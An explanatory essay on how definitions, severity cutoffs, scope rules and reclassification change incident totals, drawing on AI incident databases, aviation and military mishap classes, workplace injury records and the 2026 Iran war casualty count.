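# How Incident Definitions Change the Apparent Safety Record of AI

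## What has to be decided before an incident can be counted?

An incident reporting system collects accounts of events that caused or could have caused harm, so that the people responsible can learn from them and outsiders can monitor safety. Aviation, medicine, industry and the armed forces have run such systems for decades. Readers commonly treat their yearly totals as safety records and take a falling total to mean that flying, surgery or factory work has become safer. Similar records are now emerging for artificial intelligence (AI). Several public databases gather news stories about AI systems that harmed people, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have ordered some developers to report certain failures to the authorities. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled three of the databases and counted 9,001 AI incidents between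 January 2016 and September 2026.

To reach that number, the team first had to decide that a lawsuit over a harmful event belongs to the same incident as the event, and that a news report of a danger that has not yet caused harm does not count. Different rules would have produced a different total from the same news. A safety record depends on both what happened and what somebody decided to count, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

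### Incidents, accidents, near misses and hazards

Medicine has a useful vocabulary for incidents, partly because its terms used to be so inconsistent. One survey found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event". A drafting group for the World Health Organization then set out to agree on common terms, and *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) explains several of them using the example of a blood transfusion. If someone connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's drip but notices before the infusion starts, that is a near miss. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the patient dies of the reaction, it is a harmful incident. The original mistake is the same each time, and all three cases count as incidents because the group's definition includes any event that caused, or could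 have caused, unnecessary harm to a patient.

Aviation divides events differently. US rules, in eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, define an "accident" as an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. An "incident" is an occurrence "other than an accident" that affects or could affect safety. A death can therefore count as an incident in a hospital but not on an airliner. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, also defines a "serious incident" as an event that was nearly an accident. According to BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a sheet from Malta's air accident bureau, the difference between an accident and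 a serious incident "lies only in the result". British investigators' examples of serious incidents in *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) include a near collision that called for an avoiding manoeuvre and a crew beginning to use a closed runway.

An incident is an event that a given reporting system defines as countable, so the word means little until we know which system is using it. A near miss is an event that could have caused the harm a system counts but did not. Only some systems count near misses as incidents. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not any event has yet occurred, such as an intensive care unit that stays badly understaffed for a whole shift. These terms are used more loosely in AI. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* limits "AI incident" to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for both events and circumstances that could plausibly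 lead to it, so an AI near miss is a hazard under its definitions.

### Counts and rates

A count is the number of incidents, and a rate is that number divided by a denominator, the amount of use or exposure, such as flight hours, miles driven or questions put to a chatbot. The two can move in opposite directions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 in the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles file with the US road safety regulator. It estimated that the vehicles' yearly mileage rose from about 57 million to about 187 million over the same period. The count nearly doubled, while the rate fell from roughly 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4.

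The denominator in that calculation, mileage, is less certain than the incident count. The incidents come from the regulator's files, although several companies may report the same crash. No one publishes mileage year by year, so Mengesha and colleagues worked it out from an industry association's estimates and milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. Even allowing for mileage figures that are wrong by a factor of 1.5, they estimated a 91 per cent probability that use had grown while the incident rate fell.

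An incident rate corrects for growth in AI use but not for how incidents are defined, because its numerator still depends on every choice that shaped the count.

### The chain of decisions

Researchers on workplace injury developed a model for thinking about those choices long before AI databases existed. *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) adapted an Australian "filter" model to US records. An injury enters the national statistics only if the worker recognises it as work-related and tells a supervisor, the supervisor accepts it, somebody logs it, and the government's survey samples that log, and cases drop out at every step. In one study the paper cites, of 98 employees at several industrial plants, more than 85 per cent had work-related symptoms and 30 per cent had lost time or worked under restrictions because of them, but fewer than 5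 per cent had officially reported a problem.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel for AI, with six filters between a harm and a public database: detection, attribution to an AI system, recording, disclosure, capture by the database and fit with its scope. Grouping the practical obstacles together and splitting "scope" into its parts gives six decisions and makes it easier to see how definitions change the total.

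Someone has to notice the event and recognise it as an incident. Automated monitoring detects some AI incidents, but not all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

The event must also be in scope, which depends on whose events and which systems the record covers. Scope rules can exclude many events before anyone considers harm. The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) found that 83 per cent of employers generally did not have to record injuries, because they had fewer than 11 employees or belonged to an industry with a history of low injury rates. The employers who did have to keep records had an estimated 53 million of the more than 112 million workers in the private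 sector.

The next decision is the severity cutoff, the level of injury, damage or cost at which an event becomes reportable or enters a higher class. US employers don't have to log an injury that needed only first aid. In US aviation, a hospital stay makes an injury "serious" if it lasts more than 48 hours and begins within seven days of the injury. Military aviation classifies its mishaps partly by cost.

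An event above the cutoff still has to be assigned to a category. US aviation rules don't count damage confined to one failed engine as "substantial damage", so if nobody is badly hurt, the failure is recorded as an incident and doesn't add to the accident total.

The next decision is what to count as one incident. It might be a press report, an event, a person harmed or a whole series of similar failures. Allmendinger and colleagues chose the harmful event or continuing episode. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of unit among the field's unsolved problems, since one flawed model can fail in the same way in thousands of places, which could count as one incident or thousands.

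Finally, someone has to decide whether to make the incident public. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. Companies seldom volunteer the information elsewhere. The companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents that the same team matched to their US securities filings.

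All this fits in one line:

T = Σ (Nᵢ × Sᵢ × Cᵢ × Kᵢ × Uᵢ × Pᵢ)

T is the reported total. The sign Σ means "add up over all events", and the small i stands for each event in turn. Each letter in the brackets is 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. Did anyone notice the event (N)? Was it in scope (S)? Did it pass the cutoff (C)? Did it enter the category that the total covers (K)? Did it open a new incident rather than join one already on the list (U)? Did the record-keeper publish it (P)? Because the formula multiplies the answers, an event adds 1 to the total if every answer is yes and 0 if any answer is no.

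### Ten events, one incident

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that handles orders and refunds for online shops, and publishes a total of "serious AI incidents" each quarter. Its rules cover the agent in live use, set the cutoff at a loss of $10,000, count repeats of one fault as one incident, and exclude from the public list anything protected by a confidentiality agreement. Ten things go wrong in one quarter.

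| Event | Loss | N | S | C | K | U | P | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent pays one shop's refunds twice | $40,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Same fault at a second shop | $15,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3. Agent deletes a shop's order records (confidential) | $25,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Agent grants a wrong discount | $6,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
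| 5. Agent ships goods to an old address | $900 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 6. Agent orders a $200,000 payment to a stranger; the bank blocks it | $0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 7. Test copy of the agent wipes a database | $12,000 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 8. Another supplier's chatbot insults a customer | $0 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 9. Agent overcharges thousands of buyers by a few cents | $30,000 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
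| 10. Agent quotes a wrong delivery date | $200 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

A dash means the question did not arise. The company noticed eight of the ten events. Six of those eight were in scope, and three of those six passed the cutoff. Those three events counted as two incidents, and the company published one. Event 6, the near miss, might well be the event a safety engineer would most want to study, but it fails the cutoff because the bank caught it in time.

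The same result comes from multiplying the share that survives each step: 8/10 × 6/8 × 3/6 × 3/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/10. Mengesha and colleagues describe the same effect in real databases, where biases at successive stages multiply. Halving the share that survives any one step halves the total if the other shares stay the same, so a reader can't tell from the total alone which step changed.

Changing a single decision can change the total. If the company lowers the cutoff to $5,000, the wrong discount qualifies and the total becomes two. The total also becomes two if the company extends its scope to test copies, counts each event separately, or publishes the confidential case. A better audit that uncovers the overcharging would have the same effect, so the company's record would look worse because its safety work had improved. If the company files refund faults under "billing errors" from now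 on, the total drops to zero. If it makes all five changes that add an event, the quarter has six serious incidents, even though the agent did exactly the same things.

Reporting a rate instead of a count does not remove the effect of the counting rules. If the agent handled two million orders in the quarter, it had 0.5 incidents per million orders under the original rules and 3 per million under the loosened ones.

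The order of the steps can affect the count. With a cutoff of $50,000, neither refund failure qualifies alone, but a company that groups repeats before applying the cutoff has a single loss of $55,000 and must count it. If the counting unit is a person harmed, U becomes a number instead of a yes or no, and event 9, once noticed, could add more to the count than all the other events in the table combined.

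### Why draw lines at all

An incident record with no limits on what it counts would be useless. AI monitoring tools already raise so many alerts that checking them is a considerable burden, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and a broad duty to report gives the authorities the same problem. Recording even a trivial event costs money. Shared limits also make records comparable. ICAO counts a death as a fatal injury only if it occurs within thirty days of the accident, and gives "statistical uniformity" as its reason. The cutoff is medically arbitrary, but it is useful because everyone applies the same one.

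The rules for counting incidents also have to change sometimes. The AI Incident Database openly works from a growing set of rules because, it argues, there is no settled definition of artificial intelligence to build on. That seems honest enough, provided that readers know when the rules changed. Neglect can also distort the count. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, had not updated its list of industry codes since 2002, so its audits of injury records missed eight high-hazard industries. Health practitioners and others whom GAO consulted said that many of the people who kept the injury logs did not properly understand the rules.

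People sometimes change what counts as an incident because a lower count suits them. Azaroff and colleagues describe a plastics plant where the human resources manager applied a private severity cutoff, recording only injuries that required hospitalisation, cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments. OSHA cited the plant for this in 1997. Managers at a baseball cap factory changed the unit of counting by combining new and old injuries in a single report. Limiting treatment can also keep an injury out of the log without any change to the definition. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners in GAO's survey had come under pressure, from employers or from workers, to give a patient less treatment than the injury needed for this reason.

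## How much can a severity cutoff change an accident record?

Unlike the manager of the plastics plant, the US military publishes its severity cutoff. It has raised the cutoff three times since the 1980s, so its aviation record is a rare example of how a higher cutoff changes the number of accidents counted.

### The military's classes

The Pentagon calls an accident a mishap and sorts mishaps by severity, from Class A down to Class E. A mishap is Class A if it kills someone, leaves someone with a permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft, or causes damage that reaches a set dollar figure. Class B covers permanent partial disabilities, mishaps that put three or more people in hospital, and damage in a lower dollar range. Class C covers injuries that keep someone off work beyond the day of the injury, and damage in a still lower range.

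The Class A threshold was $500,000 until 1989, when the Pentagon doubled it to $1 million. The Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) raised it to $2 million, effective 1 October 2009, the first day of fiscal year 2010. The current threshold of $2.5 million took effect on 1 October 2019, according to the Naval Safety Command, which keeps the Navy's mishap records.

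| In force | Class A from | Class B from | Class C from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 to September 2009 | $1 million | $200,000 | $10,000, later $20,000 |
| October 2009 to September 2019 | $2 million | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Since October 2019 | $2.5 million | $600,000 | $60,000 |

The injury criteria have also changed, though less visibly. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996) lists the Class B injury threshold as five people hospitalized. Later rules require only three, so more events qualify.

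The Pentagon attributed the 1989 and 2009 increases to inflation, saying that as aircraft and repairs became more expensive, a fixed figure no longer identified "mishaps of similar severity". The size of the increases makes this at least plausible. Doubling over 20 years amounts to about 3.5 per cent a year, and the rise from $2 million to $2.5 million over the next ten years to about 2.3 per cent.

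### Forty mishaps

Suppose an air force has 40 Class A mishaps in a year. Sixteen involve a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the other 24 qualify on cost alone. Raising the dollar cutoff doesn't affect the 16. Its effect on the 24 depends on how quickly the number of mishaps falls as cost rises. The simplest assumption is that the number above a given cost is inversely proportional to that cost, so that half as many mishaps exceed $2 million as exceed $1 million. Doubling the cutoff then leaves 12 of the 24, and the total drops from 40 to 28, or by 30 per cent, with no change in how safely the air force flies.

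The general form is:

T = H + M ÷ kᵃ

T is the new total, H is the number of mishaps that qualify by death, disability or a destroyed aircraft, and M is the number that qualified on cost alone under the old cutoff. The cutoff rises by a factor of k relative to repair prices, and here k is 2. The exponent a measures how quickly mishaps become rarer as cost increases, and the simple assumption sets it at 1. Doubling the cutoff leaves 33 mishaps if very expensive ones are fairly common (a = 0.5) and 22 if they are rare (a = 2). The same decision could therefore remove 18 or 45 per cent of the record, and nobody can tell which without the costs of the individual mishaps.

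Leaving the cutoff unchanged also changes the record, because prices rise. Inflation of 3 per cent a year multiplies prices by 1.81 over 20 years, so damage that cost about $554,000 to repair at the start costs $1 million at the end and enters Class A. The count of 24 mishaps rises to 43, and the total rises to 59.

| | k | By death or destruction | By cost alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
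| Cutoff doubles, prices unchanged | 2 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Prices rise for 20 years, cutoff unchanged | 0.55 | 16 | 43 | 59 |
| Prices rise for 20 years, then cutoff doubles | 1.11 | 16 | 22 | 38 |

The last row is closest to what the Pentagon did between 1989 and 2009. Doubling the cutoff after 20 years of inflation nearly restores the original meaning of Class A, since 38 is close to 40. But to a reader of the yearly totals, safety would appear to decline for two decades and then suddenly improve by 36 per cent. Small yearly increases in the cutoff would have avoided both. Inflation will also lower the real value of any other fixed dollar cutoff, including the damage cutoffs for automated-vehicle crashes and in AI law.

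### Either side of October 2009

The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) gives mishap rates for each class back to 2007, including the years around the 2009 change. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, the Class A rate across all the services fell from 1.52 to 1.17 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, and the Class B rate fell from 4.84 to 1.81. Over the same two years, deaths rose from 29 to 57 and destroyed aircraft from 26 to 35. The Army's Class A rate fell even though its deaths tripled, from 9 to 27.

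That comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because a crash that kills many people still counts as one mishap, and because Class B mishaps spiked unusually in 2009. The Commission suggests that a change in classification may partly explain the spike, but the new cutoffs took effect only after that fiscal year ended, so they explain the subsequent fall much better. Averages over several years are steadier. In the table below, the averages for 2007–09 and 2010–12 are calculated from the Commission's yearly figures, and the rates for 2013–18 are the Commission's own.

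| | 2007–09 | 2010–12 | Change | 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A rate | 1.61 | 1.21 | −25% | 1.33 |
| Class B rate | 3.96 | 2.05 | −48% | 2.23 |
| Class C rate | 20.4 | 18.6 | −9% | 23.4 |
| Aircraft destroyed per year | 39 | 32 | −17% | 26 |
| Deaths per year | 43 | 41 | −5% | 33 |

Some of the fall in Class A was probably real, since the services also lost fewer aircraft. The Air Force had improved before the cutoff changed. In 2009, when the cutoff was still $1 million, its Class A rate was 0.80, the lowest in ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. (The Commission puts that year's rate at 1.26, perhaps because it also counted mishaps on the ground.) But aircraft losses and deaths fell by much less than the Class A rate, and neither explains why Class B halved.

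The repair bills are better evidence that mishaps changed class. The total cost of Class C mishaps rose from $64 million in 2009 to $100.5 million in 2010 and stayed near $100 million for the next two years, while the Class C rate fell. If flying hours were roughly steady, the average cost of a Class C mishap more than doubled between 2009 and 2010. The new cutoffs would produce such an increase, because they removed mishaps costing $20,000 to $50,000 from Class C and added those costing $200,000 to $500,000, which had been in Class B. It would be an odd coincidence if minor accidents had suddenly become more expensive at the same time.

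Neither the Pentagon's memo nor the Commission's report estimates how many mishaps the change removed from Class A. The Department of Defense did anticipate that a higher cutoff would bring the services nearer to the Secretary of Defense's goal of cutting mishap rates by 75 per cent between 2002 and 2012, without preventing any crashes. The memo therefore ordered each service to recalculate its 2002 rates under the new cutoffs. This allowed old and new rates to be compared under the same definition, but only for the baseline year.

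The Commission made no such adjustment. It left every mishap in the class that applied at the time, which it said was the usual practice in academic work, and compared 2007–12 with 2013–18. On that comparison the Class A rate fell from 1.41 to 1.33 and the Class B rate from 3.00 to 2.23. But lower cutoffs applied in the first three of those years. If those years are left out, so that the $2 million figure applies throughout, both rates rise instead, Class A by about 10 per cent and Class B by about 8 or 9. A reader who looked only at the Commission's figures for serious mishaps would therefore have been misled about the trend. The Commission's main warning still holds, because it rested on a rise in Class C mishaps, which the higher cutoff would have hidden, if anything.

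Class A status also depends on the dollar threshold more often than it used to. GAO counted 3,828 Class A flight mishaps and 3,483 destroyed aircraft from 1975 to 1995, so nearly every mishap destroyed an aircraft. The Commission counted 300 Class A mishaps and 157 destroyed aircraft from 2013 to 2018, so at least 143 of the mishaps destroyed no aircraft. Some of those killed or disabled someone, and the Commission's total includes accidents on the ground, which GAO's does not. Even so, the threshold now determines the classification in closer to half of cases, up from a small fraction, so changing it can move the total much further than before.

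### The price of an F-35

One reason for the shift is that newer aircraft are expensive to repair. In 2019, when the Pentagon was considering another increase, Military Times reported that damage to the F-35 stealth fighter's coatings and sensors could make even a towing accident Class A. Each aircraft cost between about $90 million and $115 million, depending on the version, and the Pentagon planned to buy almost 2,500. According to *U.S. Air Force Accident Classification and Monetary Valuation*, a student engineering project by Chang, Garcia and Thompson, repainting an F-35 could make a minor event Class A or B, while the same event might be only Class E on an older F-15. The students worry that pilots of expensive aircraft could lose their jobs as a result.

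Inflation raises the cost of every repair, and the services can correct for it by raising the cutoff. A change of fleet is harder to deal with, because no single cutoff suits aircraft with very different repair costs. A cutoff low enough to catch serious damage to an F-15 also catches scratches on an F-35, while one set for the F-35 puts serious damage to an F-15 in a lower class. In 2019, Major General John Rauch, then the Air Force's chief of safety, asked whether a higher cutoff would "mask problems" in cheaper, ageing aircraft and how anyone would compare 2020 with 2018. Differences in repair costs already affect comparisons between services. The Air Force's Class C rate for 2013–18 was more than five times the Army's, and the Commission attributed part of the gap to what each service's aircraft cost to repair.

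Dan Grazier of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that a higher cutoff would draw attention away from small accidents that might be symptoms of larger problems. The services keep reclassified mishaps on file and can study them as closely as they like, but in practice who investigates a mishap depends on its class. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety found that the services' safety centres usually investigate Class A and B mishaps at length, while officials in the unit handle Class C, and that the resulting reports are inconsistent and often incomplete. It left Classes D and E out of its analysis because reporting was too uneven. Grazier had a point, because a mishap that costs $1.5 million may have the same cause as one that costs $3 million. An Army general told Congress that "inches or seconds" separate a Class C from a Class A.

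The cutoff rose anyway, to $2.5 million, a year sooner than Rauch had suggested. The effect is hard to see in the Navy's record. By the formula above, with a equal to 1, a 25 per cent increase removes a fifth of the mishaps that qualify on cost alone. If those are half of Class A, the total falls by a tenth, or about one Navy mishap a year. Naval Safety Command's *Class ‘A’* (2026), a set of slides updated during the year, lists 8, 13, 12 and 8 Class A aviation mishaps for fiscal years 2016 to 2019, then 10, 13, 15, 7, 9 and 12 for 2020 to 2025. The average rose slightly, from 10.25 to 11, but a drop of one a year could easily go unnoticed when the counts vary this much.

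The records also disagree with one another. The August 2026 slides give 9 mishaps for 2024, and the February edition of *Class ‘A’* (2026) gives 10. *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (Toropin and Kessler, 2025), an Associated Press report, gives 8. The conflict is worse for 2019. The slides show fewer Navy mishaps than in 2018, but the Commission gave 2019 the Navy's highest Class A rate of any year it examined. Whatever the reason, these differences are as large as the effect of the new cutoff.

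Toropin and Kessler found that the Class A rate for the whole military rose 55 per cent between fiscal year 2020 and the first ten months of fiscal year 2024. The cutoff was $2.5 million throughout, so the 2019 change can't have caused the rise. Inflation could account for some of it, but if repair prices rose by a quarter and half of the mishaps qualified on cost alone, the formula gives an increase of only about 12 per cent. Their article describes Class A mishaps as those that cause death or permanent full disability and doesn't mention cost, so a reader would naturally assume that every one of them killed or permanently disabled someone.

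Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* counted 54 Class A mishaps in 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025. The Commission counted 56 in 2018, when the cutoff was $2 million rather than $2.5 million. Whether 2024 was slightly better than 2018 depends on whether "the same definition" means the same number of dollars or the same amount of physical damage. If it means dollars, the 2024 total is missing some mishaps that cost between $2 million and $2.5 million, and it might well have passed 56 with them included. If it means physical damage, and repair prices rose by about a quarter between the two years, then the cutoffs were equally strict and 2024 was slightly better. The Pentagon's reasoning in 2009 favours physical damage, which seems the better choice for judging safety, but using it requires a price index for aircraft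 repairs, and neither total comes with one.

### Civil accidents and the damage that doesn't count

Civil aviation avoids the price problem by defining damage in physical terms. Under Annex 13, the international standard on accident investigation, an accident must occur between the time the first person boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. It must also involve a death or serious injury, damage that weakens the aircraft's structure or harms its performance and would normally need a major repair, or an aircraft that is missing or cannot be reached. The US rule, 49 CFR 830.2, uses the same time span and defines "substantial damage" in nearly the same way.

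Both then make exceptions. The US definition excludes damage confined to one engine, bent fairings, dented skin, small punctures, ground damage to propeller or rotor blades, and damage to landing gear, wheels, tyres, brakes, flaps and wingtips. An airliner's engine costs millions of dollars, so a single ruined engine can exceed the military's Class A threshold without counting as a civil accident. Inflation and expensive paint don't affect the civil definition, but it can miss serious damage to particular parts of the aircraft.

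The 30-day limit on deaths affects the number of fatal accidents but usually not the total number of accidents. A passenger who dies of injuries on the thirty-first day normally had a serious injury already, so the event still counts as an accident.

The trend depends heavily on which severities are counted, because "accident" covers everything from a broken leg to the loss of an airliner with all on board. *Safety Improves in U.S. On-Demand Operations* (Darby, 2010) reproduces ten years of US airline accidents in the four severity classes used by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. A "damage" accident involves substantial damage but no death or serious injury, and an "injury" accident involves a serious injury but no death or substantial damage.

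| Year | Major | Serious | Injury | Damage | All accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 30 | 56 |
| 2009 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 30 |

Airlines flew about 18 million hours in each of those years, so the counts are comparable. Accidents fell by 26, or 46 per cent, and the "damage" class accounted for 20 of that drop. A cutoff at "serious" would have included only the two most severe classes, which went from six accidents to five. That is almost no improvement, but numbers that small could hardly have shown one.

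Over a longer period, the broad count has been the less sensitive measure. The Commission quotes official figures in which the US airline accident rate fell only from 0.20 to 0.17 per 100,000 flight hours between 1990 and 2017. It also cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 2.7 million boardings in 1998–2007 to one in 7.9 million more recently. The places and periods differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, flying can become much less deadly while the accident rate hardly changes, because a broken leg counts the same as a crash.

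Accident counts leave out some of the most dangerous events. One night in July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of its runway. Four airliners were waiting there to take off. The crew abandoned the landing, and the jet passed over the waiting planes, coming within about 60 feet of the ground before it climbed away. Because it hit nothing and hurt nobody, the NTSB investigated the event as an incident. It therefore did not add to the year's accident total, although a passenger's broken ankle would have.

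The Commission noted that commercial airlines keep close track of minor mishaps and near misses, so they can still learn from events below the cutoff if someone acts on those records. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Toropin and Kessler reported that investigators found the Federal Aviation Administration had not addressed earlier warnings about the danger from helicopters around the airport.

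## What happens to the total when events move to another category?

Reclassification means moving an event, or a whole kind of event, from one category to another after the categories or the rules for using them have been set. Unlike a severity cutoff, which removes events because they are too small, reclassification can remove an event from a total even if its severity stays the same. The event often stays in the record but no longer adds to the number that people quote. The US military's casualty count for the 2026 war with Iran is a clear example, because there is little room to argue about the severity of a death.

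### Eighteen deaths, then fourteen

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military named its campaign Operation Epic Fury. The Pentagon's online database of official casualty figures, the Defense Casualty Analysis System, sorts the dead and wounded by operation. By 13 May it listed 13 deaths and 404 wounded under Epic Fury, according to USAFacts' *How many people have died in the US military, and how?* A helicopter crash that killed a Navy pilot later brought the deaths to 14. A ceasefire began in April, President Trump declared the operation terminated in a letter to Congress on 1 May, and the United States and Iran signed an interim deal in mid-June.

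Fighting resumed on 7 July. Ten days later Iranian missiles and drones hit a base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. A fourth soldier died in Iraq the next day, during the controlled detonation of a downed Iranian drone. The Pentagon first added all four to the Epic Fury toll. On Tuesday 21 July the database showed 18 killed and 482 wounded, Toropin reported for the Associated Press in *U.S. troops killed recently were moved from the Iran war death toll* (2026). The count then dropped to 14 killed and 420 wounded, on Wednesday according to Toropin and on Thursday according to ABC News' *Pentagon lowers count of Iran war dead and wounded* (2026).

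Pentagon spokesmen blamed "temporary data disruptions" and denied that anyone was hiding casualties. But on the same Thursday, defence officials indicated that they were reclassifying the July casualties because of the ceasefire, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon reveals hundreds of new Iran war casualties*. That weekend the database gained a new heading, "Overseas Operations", for casualties since 7 July. It listed the four soldiers by name, along with 207 wounded.

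Associated Press' *Pentagon has new casualty category for renewed US-Iran fighting* (2026) reports a different explanation, which a Pentagon official gave the following Tuesday. The official said the military had decided to classify casualties from the latest strikes separately because Epic Fury had concluded. This fits the evidence much better than a data fault, which might delete four names but would be unlikely to create a new category with its own start date. Mistakes during the change of categories could still explain some of that week's confusion.

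| Date in 2026 | Deaths: Epic Fury | Deaths: Overseas Operations | Deaths: sum | Wounded: Epic Fury | Wounded: Overseas Operations | Wounded: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 18 | – | 18 | 482 | – | 482 |
| 24 July | 14 | – | 14 | 420 | – | 420 |
| 26 July | 14 | 4 | 18 | 417 | 207 | 624 |
| 30 October | 15 | 8 | 23 | 417 | 448 | 865 |

The deaths added up to 18 on both 21 July and 26 July, so anyone who knew about both headings could still find the full total. For a few days in between, the four deaths appeared under no heading, so the answer to "did the record-keeper publish it?" (P in the first section's formula) was no. The Pentagon then published them again under the new heading, but they failed the category test (K) for any total that covered only Epic Fury.

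Between 21 and 26 July, the number of wounded listed under Epic Fury fell by 65, while the total across both headings rose by 142. The new heading included many wounded troops whom the Pentagon had not previously disclosed. On 20 July, its chief spokesman had put the number injured since 7 July at nearly 100, less than half the figure published six days later. Further attacks may explain part of the difference, and so may late diagnoses, since the spokesman described most of the injuries as minor concussions.

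The effect of the split grew over time because the Pentagon counted every new casualty under Overseas Operations, and the Epic Fury figure could change only through corrections. *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (Frank, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports Pentagon figures of 417 wounded under Epic Fury in both late July and late October. A reader who checked only that heading would have seen almost no new American casualties. By late October, it left out 8 of the 23 deaths and more than half of the wounded.

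### Splitting a war by date

The Pentagon's records show that it had done something similar before, although ABC News called separating the phases of a war in this way "unprecedented". The Department of Defense's *Casualty Status* (2025) divides the Iraq war into Operation Iraqi Freedom, up to 31 August 2010, and Operation New Dawn, from the next day until the end of 2011. It also divides the war in Afghanistan at the end of 2014. The Iraq headings list 4,419 and 74 military deaths, so a reader who quoted only the larger figure would miss less than 2 per cent of the total. In Afghanistan, the later heading lists 109 of 2,328 military deaths, or about 5 per cent.

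Those splits distort the totals so little partly because they came late in long wars. Their boundaries are also published. The casualty sheet gives the dates of each Iraq operation and the countries and seas it covers. If someone is injured in one operation and dies during the next, the sheet counts the death under the first. Anyone can therefore add the figures together without double counting.

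The Iran split came with much less documentation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Veterans groups voice concern over Pentagon casualty distinctions*, the Epic Fury category runs to 6 July, two months after the president declared the operation over. The official who said that Epic Fury had concluded would not give a formal end date. Testifying to Congress in July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not argue that the war was over, and he offered cost estimates for it that ran to 30 September. The scope of the new heading, "Overseas Operations", was also unclear. It could in principle include casualties unrelated to Iran, and the Pentagon did not answer when ABC News asked about the change.

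Ending an operation on paper also had legal consequences. US law limits military action without congressional approval to 60 days, and the administration maintained that the renewed fighting had restarted the clock. ABC News' *Pentagon quietly updates how it categorizes Iran war casualties* (2026) quotes Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, who called this an "absurd ruse". In Massie's view, the Pentagon was pretending that a brief ceasefire had separated two wars. In *The Pentagon Found a New Way to Undercount U.S. Casualties in Iran*, Turse (2026) quotes an anonymous government official who said the new method was "designed to obscure the count" but also blamed incompetence for some of the confusion. An anonymous remark is weak evidence of intent, but the administration had a reason to want two operations instead of one, whether or not that reason drove the change to the database.

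Lawmakers mostly asked what rule the Pentagon used to assign casualties to operations. On 23 July, twelve senators asked Hegseth, among other things, whether the Pentagon had filed any casualties in the region under other operations (Senator Kelly's office, 2026). In August, Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman who represented one of the four soldiers, demanded that the Pentagon restore their names to the Epic Fury count. His letter also asked which "policy, guidance, or criteria" determine whether a casualty belongs to a named operation (Representative Meeks's office, 2026). A published answer would have let outsiders judge the reclassification without guessing at anyone's motives.

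David Lapan, a former Pentagon spokesman, also objected. He told Task & Purpose that casualty reports were one of the few ways the public could judge how the war was going, because the department released so little else. In *How the Pentagon counts — and leaves out — troops killed in war* (Nieberg, 2026), Joe Plenzler, a retired Marine Corps spokesman, said the categories meant nothing to a taxpayer who "just wants to know" how many people had died since the war began. The categories may still be useful to the military, which has to organise its records by operation. The Pentagon could largely resolve Plenzler's complaint by printing the combined total above them.

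The label can also affect the people counted, because a service member's permanent record depends on which operations the Pentagon says they took part in. Jess Finucan of Iraq and Afghanistan Veterans of America, an advocacy group, warned in the Daily Herald's *Pentagon relabels U.S. casualties caused by Iran amid scrutiny of wartime transparency* that this record affects commendations, medical care and survivors' benefits. Finucan was describing a risk, not a benefit someone had already lost.

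### Killed by the enemy, or killed in the war

The Pentagon also classifies each death under either heading as hostile if it results from enemy action and as non-hostile if it results from something else, such as illness, suicide or most accidents. Of the first 13 deaths under Epic Fury, seven were hostile. The other six were the crew of a refuelling aircraft that crashed in Iraq in March. According to Frank, the two headings together included 11 hostile and 12 non-hostile deaths by the end of October.

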